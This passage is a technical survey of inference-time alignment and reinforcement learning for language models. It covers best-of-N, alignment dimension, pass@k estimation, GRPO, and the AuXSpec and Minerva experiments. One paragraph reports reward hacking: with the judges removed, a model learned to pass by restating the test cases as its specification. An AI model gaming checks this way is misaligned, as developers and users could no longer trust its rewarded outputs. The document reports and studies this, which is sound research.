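Whether best-of-N is a poor method depends partly on how performance is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a reward's numerical size means little when annotators only compare responses. They measure a policy by its win rate against the base policy, and a reward model by how often it ranks two typical responses differently from the true reward. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

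The conclusion changes because the earlier lower bounds rely on rare responses with very high rewards. A policy that outputs a response with reward 100 in 1% of cases gains 1 in average reward but at most half a percentage point in win rate.

A rare target still matters if a policy could output it every time. Suppose the target beats everything else and has a base probability of one in a million, but the reward model scores it the same as ordinary responses. Sriraman and Block's measure counts a wrongly predicted tie as half an error, so the reward model's error is only about one in a million. Yet a policy that always outputs the target would win almost every comparison, while a learner that cannot identify it wins only about half. Their lower bound uses a similar construction, which hides extra reward on a set of responses that is rare under the base policy and unlikely under the learner's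 policy.

They also propose a variant that draws a large sample and returns a random response from a fixed top share, such as the best-scoring 1%. When the sample is large, no response becomes more than about 100 times as likely as before, so performance does not decay as n grows. Like the χ² penalty, this variant limits genuine targets as much as overrated responses.

### A separate target for every prompt

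Suppose now that there are M prompts, each with N possible responses and its own target, and that the targets are independent. A reward query about one prompt then gives no information about the others. The learner's best plan is to test responses to one prompt until it finds the target, then start on the next. Switching prompts early does not help, because each miss raises the chance that the next query on the same prompt finds the target. This plan takes (N + 1)/2 queries per prompt on average, so the total number of queries is of order M·N. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, the total is about 500,000.

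Training on any number of these prompts also doesn't help the learner with a new one. The new prompt's target is still uniformly distributed, so the learner guesses it with probability 1/N.

A rule shared across prompts can eliminate almost all of these queries. Suppose the target for prompt i is response i + s, wrapping around from 1,000 to 1, with the same unknown s for every prompt. The learner can then find s with about 500 queries on one prompt, which gives it the targets for all 1,000 prompts and any new ones. If the prompts fall into 20 topics and each topic has its own s, the learner needs about 10,000 queries in total.

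The rule has to let the learner find the target, not just recognise it. A proof checker applies the same logic to every theorem, but knowing that logic does not reveal the proof of a new theorem. Techniques from earlier proofs may narrow the search, by an amount that depends on the theorems.

### Choosing a good response to a new prompt

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) characterises when labels from some prompts are enough to select good responses to others. Each response has a reward of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The base policy produces a good response with probability at least γ for essentially every prompt. The learner sees m training prompts, each with k labelled responses from the base policy. On a new prompt, it receives k unlabelled responses and must pick a good one.

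Their answer depends on the *alignment dimension* of the family of possible reward functions. Given d pairs of responses, each with its prompt, there are 2^d ways to mark one response in every pair. The family "shatters" the d pairs if, for each of these ways, some function in the family gives the marked responses 1 and the unmarked ones 0. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that the family can shatter. Hanneke and colleagues prove that selection is learnable to any accuracy from a finite amount of data exactly when this dimension is finite.

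For M prompts with independent targets, the dimension is M, because each prompt's target can be either member of a chosen pair, regardless of the other targets. With the shared shift s, the dimension is 1, because the outcome for one pair determines s. For infinitely many prompts with independent targets, no finite amount of training is enough.

When the dimension is finite, the learner trains a comparator on pairs that contain one good and one bad response. On a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose there are B bad candidates and the comparator judges every mixed pair correctly. Each good candidate wins at least B times, while a bad one can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones, so the winner is good. For γ = 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, the theorem requires 37 candidates per prompt, or 666 comparisons. The number of training prompts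 is of order k²d divided by the permitted error rate, up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound uses d shattered pairs of responses, with a hidden coin toss deciding which response in each pair is good. The base policy picks a pair uniformly and outputs either member with equal probability, so half of its responses are good. With m training prompts and k responses to each, training reveals the coin tosses for at most mk pairs. If d is at least 4mk², the candidates for a new prompt all come from unrevealed pairs at least three-quarters of the time, and the learner's choice is then right only half the time. Its average error is therefore at least 3/8. With 1,000 training prompts and ten responses to each, the bound applies to families with an alignment dimension of at least 400,000.

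Good responses are common in this construction, but the learner cannot tell which ones are good, so more sampling would not help.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that a learner can sometimes choose good responses without predicting rewards accurately. In one example, each prompt has a response A that is always good and a response B that is good on an unpredictable set of prompts. No learner can predict B's reward on new prompts, but choosing A whenever it appears always gives a good response. The alignment dimension is 0, even though the VC dimension is infinite.

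In a second example, responses are numbered, and those up to an unknown cutoff are good. The cutoff differs between prompts. The base policy outputs only the last good response and the first bad one. The learner can choose the lower number, but a reward model that has to label each response good or bad in advance is wrong nearly half the time on new prompts. This is weak evidence against ordinary reward models, because they give graded scores, and a score that falls as the number rises would solve the example. Hanneke and colleagues leave the case of real-valued reward models open.

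### One unusual prompt among many

A shared rule helps only if the learner can infer all of it from the labelled prompts. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a problem in which a learner that samples prompts uniformly misses an important part of the rule. There are M prompts with two responses each, and the reward is linear in two features. The better response's feature vector minus the worse one's is (1, 0) for M − 1 prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is α/2 higher on every prompt.

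Suppose the learner collects labels for T prompts, with T much smaller than M. It probably never samples the unusual prompt, and if α is large, the annotators probably prefer the better response every time. The best-fitting weights of length at most α are then (α, 0), which put all the weight on the first feature. On the unusual prompt, these weights predict a difference of −α/2, so the learner picks the worse response.

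Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(M − 1), which gives this outcome a probability of at least 1 − 2T/M. With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, the learner fails at least 98% of the time, and its loss on the unusual prompt is 13.8.

They describe this as a constant error, but they measure it on the worst prompt. Averaged over the million prompts, the loss is about 0.000014. The reward gap also has to grow with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so that the labels are almost free of noise. With a moderate gap and many labels, the data would determine the first weight but not the second, so the result would depend on how the learner broke ties.

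A learner that can choose its prompts easily avoids the problem. It can tell from the features that the unusual prompt points in an unexplored direction, and one comparison there gives the right answer almost every time. Das and colleagues' algorithm chooses the prompt and pair of responses it is most uncertain about, and its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

### Biased labels in rare contexts

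Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, also studies feedback that matters only in a few contexts, but reaches a much broader conclusion, which the subtitle sums up as "Why the Gap Always Wins". The proof uses two worlds, + and −. Contexts arrive at random, and a share α of them are hard. The two worlds' rewards differ only on the hard contexts, where the labels favour the truly better action with probability 1/2 + ε in world + and 1/2 − ε in world −. On all other contexts, the labels are coin flips. If γ is the reward at stake on the hard contexts, the theorem gives a loss after n queries of at least

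(γ/4) exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε),

in one of the two worlds.

This bound shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, so it does not show that the gap persists however many queries the learner makes. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound after 10,000 queries is less than a ten-thousandth of γ. Gaikwad's second theorem describes a learner that can reduce the loss to any desired level. An oracle tells the learner which contexts are hard, and the learner chooses between the worlds by majority vote over the labels from those contexts. In the same example, about 23,000 queries bring the loss down to 1% of γ.

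The definition of the labels also conflicts with the proofs. Suppose there are two actions, as in the experiment that Gaikwad proposes. On a hard context, the better action is a in world + and b in world −. In world +, the labels favour a with probability 1/2 + ε. In world −, they favour b with probability 1/2 − ε, so they again favour a with probability 1/2 + ε. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the majority vote cannot distinguish them.

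The proofs instead assume that the same label has probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. With two actions, the labels are then noisy but favour the truly better action in both worlds, so enough of them will close the gap. Under the written definition, the gap would persist, for the same reason as in the two-rewards argument, but the second theorem would be false. The preprint describes synthetic experiments that might have exposed the conflict, but has only placeholders for their figures.

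Even with the corrected definition, the construction is not a needle family. The learner makes one decision between two worlds, so the bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. The problem is difficult because labels are noisy and the learner must wait for hard contexts, each of which takes 1/α draws on average to arrive. The bound therefore has to be on the number of contexts that arrive, including those the learner skips. In the example, the majority vote needs only about 230 labels from hard contexts, and a learner that could ask annotators about those contexts directly would need no more than about 230 labels in total.

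## How rare rewarded responses are in language models

The proofs treat p, the target's probability under the base policy, as given. For a real language model, researchers have to estimate p by generating many responses to the same prompt and counting how many a checker accepts. When p is small, the count is often zero, which only gives an upper limit on p.

### Estimating a small probability

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt this is the earlier 1 − (1 − p)^k, and benchmarks report the average over prompts. Putting the observed success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. Researchers instead draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

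1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-response subsets that contain no correct response. Each subset is itself a fair sample of k independent draws, so the estimate is right on average. With two correct responses among 64, it puts pass@8 at 23.6%, whereas using 2/64 as p gives 22.4%.

If none of the n responses is correct, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, even though p may be positive. The 95% upper limit on p is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because a larger p would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. For 256 draws, the limit is 1.2%. A target with a probability of one in 1,000 is missing from 256 draws 77% of the time. Showing at the same confidence level that p is below one in a million would take about three million draws with no successes.

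Zero counts are especially misleading when researchers use them to select prompts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on each of 100 prompts. With 256 draws per prompt, about eight prompts will show no success. If the researchers then train the model and sample again, they may report that it now solves most of the eight prompts it couldn't solve before. But the starting model would also solve about seven of them with another 256 draws per prompt. To show that training created a new ability, researchers therefore need fresh samples from the starting model as a control.

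### When every response in a group fails

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train language models on rewards from a checker. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the checker assigns each one a reward. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one response out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

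Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse these finite groups. A group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each response succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a group of G = 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so about 98 in every 100 groups are wasted. If p is one in a million, about one group in 62,500 is useful. When a success does appear, the update favours it strongly, so most of the delay comes before the first success, as in the two-response example for online DPO.

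A mixed group can also do harm. Suppose a prompt has a common correct approach and a rare one, and let μ be the total probability of a correct response and τ the probability of the rare approach. The group contains successes and failures but misses the rare approach with probability

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G.

For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability that a group reinforces only the common approach is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The responses in a small group often all receive the same reward, which leaves the policy unchanged, and large groups usually include the rare approach. Groups of intermediate size are therefore the most likely to reinforce only the common approach, which can make the rare one less likely even as the overall success rate rises.

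On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 with groups of eight than with groups of two. Their remedy multiplies a group's advantages by a power of its failure rate, so that prompts the model already solves count for less. With groups of eight, this raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. Two variants of GRPO gained 3.2 and 3.6 points with the same remedy. It doesn't help when every response to a prompt fails, because the advantages it multiplies are already zero.

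### Measured failure rates

In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify computer-security reports, for example by naming the type of software weakness a report describes. Their collection has 32,000 training questions with known answers. To build a set of worked responses, they sampled responses to each question from a teacher model, stopping after two accepted responses or 32 attempts. Of the teacher's 880,782 attempts, 16,807 were accepted, or about one in 52.

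A question with only one accepted response also continues to the cap of 32, so reaching the cap does not mean that every attempt failed. A question with a 5% success rate still has a 52% chance of ending with fewer than two accepted responses.

The totals limit how many questions had no accepted responses. Each question could have at most two, so given the total number accepted, no more than 8,403 questions had two. The teacher made 143,218 fewer attempts than the maximum of 1,024,000. It could stop early on a question only after two accepted responses, skipping at most 30 attempts, so at least 4,774 questions had two. Therefore, between 74% and 85% of the questions ran out of attempts before they had two accepted responses, and between 62% and 74% had none. The paper mentions quality filters only for later stages, so the rejected responses appear to have had wrong answers rather than poor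 explanations.

Even for the questions with no success, 32 failures show only that p is below about 9%. The set of possible answers can also be small. The weakness catalogue has 944 identifiers, so a learner that could try them one by one would find the right one within 944 queries. A model that samples its answers can take far longer if it keeps repeating a few wrong ones.

Sampling results from the same paper suggest that this happens. After GRPO training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model matched 5.6% of threat-detection rules to the right attack technique with one draw per rule, and only 7.9% with eight. If it had a 5.6% chance on every rule, eight draws would have matched 37%. The average success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate on hard prompts.

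*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a harder task. Models read a programming problem and write a formal specification in the proof language Lean, stating precisely what counts as a correct output. A specification passes if it compiles, gives the right verdicts on test cases and satisfies several language-model judges. During reinforcement learning of a 27-billion-parameter model, about a quarter of responses passed, counting attempts to repair earlier failures. If every problem had been equally hard, about 1% of groups of 16 responses would have had no passing response. The actual figure was 37%, and 47% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

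How rare a correct response is depends heavily on the model. The table shows results on the same 300 held-out specification problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after AuXSpec training | 65.7% | 84.3% |

The success rate also depends on the prompt and the scoring method. On Verina, a separate set of 189 problems, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The developers of VeriSpecGen, an earlier system, had reported 14.7% for the same model with their own prompt and evaluation program. Adding test cases to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@1 on Verina from 42.1% to 85.1%. A correct response can therefore be rare for one model and prompt but common for another, even when the task and the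 correct answers are the same.

### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

If p is merely small, training can raise it, and the model then needs fewer attempts. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also finds responses that the starting model would practically never give. Yue and co-authors (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts per problem. This suggests that training made some solutions the base model already produced more likely and others less likely.

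Mingjie Liu and co-authors (2025) and Yuan and co-authors (2025), both cited by Plyusov and colleagues, disagree. They argue that long or carefully scaled training can expand the range of problems a model is able to solve. According to Wang and colleagues, the reported expansion under long training is largest where the starting model is weak.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to settle the matter with a theorem about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker provides the rewards. In the paper's model, a policy is a set of weights on solution strategies, with the same weights for every prompt. Strategy j solves prompt x with probability q_xj, so the policy's success rate on x is the weighted average of these probabilities. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(τ f_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success rate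 over all prompts and τ measures the amount of training, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

For example, suppose strategy A solves 90% of prompts and strategy B solves only the other 10%. The base policy uses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so its pass@1 is 58%. Training favours A because its average success is higher. Once the probability of using A reaches 0.99, pass@1 is 89%. But the model solves B's prompts in only 1% of samples, so pass@10 has fallen from 99.9% to 91%.

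Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. For the base model to overtake the trained one at large k, the prompts that the base model solves least often must also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, as B's prompts do. Training then lowers the success rate on these prompts further, and they determine pass@k when k is large.

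The conclusion fails without these assumptions, as the paper's own examples show. In one example, each of three strategies is the best on a different one of three prompts. The third strategy solves its own prompt every time and the other two prompts 96% of the time. Moving weight to it from the other two strategies, in suitable proportions, raises average success without lowering the success rate on any prompt. Losses also disappear if training adjusts a separate policy for each prompt. A language model is somewhere between these cases, since it can choose a method after reading the prompt but uses the same parameters for all prompts. The abstract states without qualification that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. The theorem supports this claim only under its assumptions and for a fixed list of strategies, so it does not cover a model that learns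 a new strategy or combines old ones into something more capable.

### The AuXSpec comparison

The AuXSpec experiment is one of the more direct tests, because it records which problems each model solves. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,492 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 8,579 other programming problems. They tested the model on the 300 held-out problems before and after reinforcement learning, drawing 64 responses per problem before and 32 after. For problems that a model had not yet solved, they drew more responses, up to 256 in total.

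| Solved within 256 draws | Problems |
|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
| Only after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Only before reinforcement learning | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

Pass@256 was 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. A split of 33 to 1 is far too uneven to be due to chance. The trained model solved more problems with eight draws (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256. The trained model was ahead at every k up to 256, so the crossover seen in the earlier comparison did not occur within this range.

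Despite this result, the starting model might have solved the 33 problems with more draws. For each of them, 256 failures show only that p is below about 1.2%, and the model's pass@k was still rising, by 4.3 points between 64 and 128 draws and by 2.7 points between 128 and 256. The reinforcement learning used about 363,000 responses, enough to give each test problem another 1,200 draws. If p were one in 1,000, those draws would have a 70% chance of solving a given problem. However, the trained model can also be used on new problems, while the extra draws would help only with these 300.

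The comparison is also harder to interpret because reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model that had lost some of its general abilities. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 69.3%. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore reflect recovered skills rather than new ones. Wang and colleagues did not run the original model at k = 256, so the results don't show which of these problems it could already solve.

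The checker is also imperfect. Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 specifications that had passed and confirmed 90. More draws give a model more chances to produce a faulty specification that passes, and a model trained against similar judges may have learned what they accept. These effects could account for some of the 33 problems but are unlikely to explain them all. Reinforcement learning probably made many very rare successes common, but we cannot tell from 256 draws whether any of them had been entirely absent before.

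### Starting with no observed success

Wang and colleagues also started from a model with no successes. They sampled 1,200 specifications from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, four for each test problem, and none compiled. The model's average success rate was therefore probably below 0.25%, although four failures are very little evidence about any single problem. Fine-tuning on the worked examples raised pass@1 to 1.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 9.3% after 60 steps and 24.0% after 120, and it was still rising at that point.

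This is a large improvement from an observed zero, but the first successes came from the worked examples, not from reinforcement learning. Many of the original failures had simple causes, such as using the syntax of an older version of Lean. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of success, and that examples from related problems can provide it.

AuXSpec gives partial credit. A response earns 0.1 if it fails to compile, 0.2 if it compiles but fails the tests, 0.4 if it fails only the final quality check, and 1 if it passes everything. Even when no response in a group passes, some usually get further than others, so the group still produces an update. Among groups with no passing response, 88% had unequal rewards for the 27-billion-parameter model and 86% for the 9-billion-parameter one. With a reward of 0 or 1, none of these groups would have produced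 an update.

Credit for compiling, like the scores in the earlier "trap", does not depend on which response is the target, but it can still shorten a language model's search by making the model stop producing invalid code. Test results can give more direct information about the specification. However, Wang and colleagues calculated the benefit from recorded training responses. None of their ablation runs, which each removed one component of the method, used a reward of only 0 or 1, so the effect on the final model is unknown.

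A more generous reward can also train the wrong behavior. When Wang and colleagues removed the language-model judges, the 9-billion-parameter model learned to pass by restating the given test cases as the specification. Late in training, 85% of its specifications earned the full reward, but only 20% met the usual standard on the held-out problems. Rewarded responses had become common because the reward no longer singled out the intended kind of specification.

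AuXSpec also trains models to correct their own failed responses, using compiler messages or comments from the judges. After roughly equal numbers of training problems, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@1 of 21.8%, compared with 14.7% for one trained without repairs. With about 6,200 problems, the gap was smaller, 46.7% compared with 43.1%.

Feedback on failures helps after training too. On 75 programming-contest problems, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 61.3% with 16 independent attempts. When it could revise each failure using feedback from the compiler and judges, it solved 82.7% within 16 attempts. With compiler messages alone, it solved 44.0%, because the process stopped at the first specification that compiled, even if it was wrong. The judges' comments depend on the problem as well as the response, so this differs from the needle-in-a-haystack search,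 where every miss returns the same 0.

**Revealing the answer.** In Minerva, if none of a group's eight responses earns full marks, a slowly updated copy of the model receives the correct answer and writes four explanations that lead to it. A checker and several filters select at most one explanation, and the main model trains on it as a response to the original question, without the answer in the prompt.

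The Minerva method had its largest effects where the starting model almost never succeeded. Llama 3.2 named the right attack technique for 1.0% of scenarios before training, 5.2% after GRPO and 21.8% after Minerva. On the detection rules, which were not in the training data, the figures were 1.2%, 5.3% and 20.1%. Supervised training on a fixed set of worked responses, most of them written with the answer visible, reached 16.8% and 11.6% without any reinforcement learning. Revealing answers did not always help, since STaR-CTI, which also used them, scored only 4.2% and 1.9%.

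Across four models and 12 tests, Minerva's average advantage over GRPO was 4.3 points, but for one model it was only 0.4. Alam and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, giving GRPO 12 responses per group instead of eight reduced the number of groups with no reward but lowered the average test score from 56.0 to 53.9. Training on the correct answers without explanations, on the same schedule as Minerva, scored 57.8, compared with 60.2 for the full method.

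These gains do not contradict the lower bounds on search, because the developers already had the answers. Revealing the correct label to the learner replaces the many reward queries it would otherwise need to find the answer. Developers cannot do this for a proof that nobody has written.

A simple way to make a model explore is to reward randomness with an *entropy bonus*. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) found that training collapsed sooner with this bonus than with plain GRPO. GRPO suppresses rare but useful tokens such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can begin a new line of reasoning. The entropy bonus failed to protect these tokens and made irrelevant ones more common. The paper's alternative protects unlikely tokens only if their probability is above a threshold. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model,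 it averaged 60.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above the best earlier method.

This supports selective exploration over added randomness. But average accuracy mostly reflects problems the model already solves some of the time, so the result does not show that the method can find a first success on a problem the model has never solved. The threshold could even make a first success harder to find, because the method treats tokens below it as noise and the target may need one of them.

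### Judgements by people

All of these training experiments rely on automatic checkers, and AuXSpec also uses language-model judges. A checker can grade every draw with little effort, which makes pass@256 measurable. With human graders, the same measurement could take up to 76,800 judgments for 300 prompts.

Human preference data also don't show when all the sampled responses were poor, as a checker's scores would. If all 16 responses to a mathematics problem are wrong, the checker gives each a reward of zero, and the developers can count the group as wasted. An annotator comparing two poor responses still marks one as better, so the model trains on that label and nothing in the dataset shows that a much better response was missing.

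Success is also harder to define. To check a language-model judge, Alam and colleagues asked two people to score the quality of 100 responses. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge's preferences also differed from the checker's scores. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge preferred the writing of two other methods to Minerva's, although Minerva had the highest average test score. If different judges favour different responses, the target and its probability depend on the judge.

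A developer could still measure rarity by fixing a standard in advance. For instance, a response might count as a success if at least nine out of ten annotators prefer it to a typical response from the base policy. The annotators would then judge a large random sample for each prompt, including responses that a reward model scores poorly. None of these five papers reports such a measurement. Even if annotators judged 1,000 responses to one prompt and found no successes, the developer could conclude only that p is probably below 0.3%.
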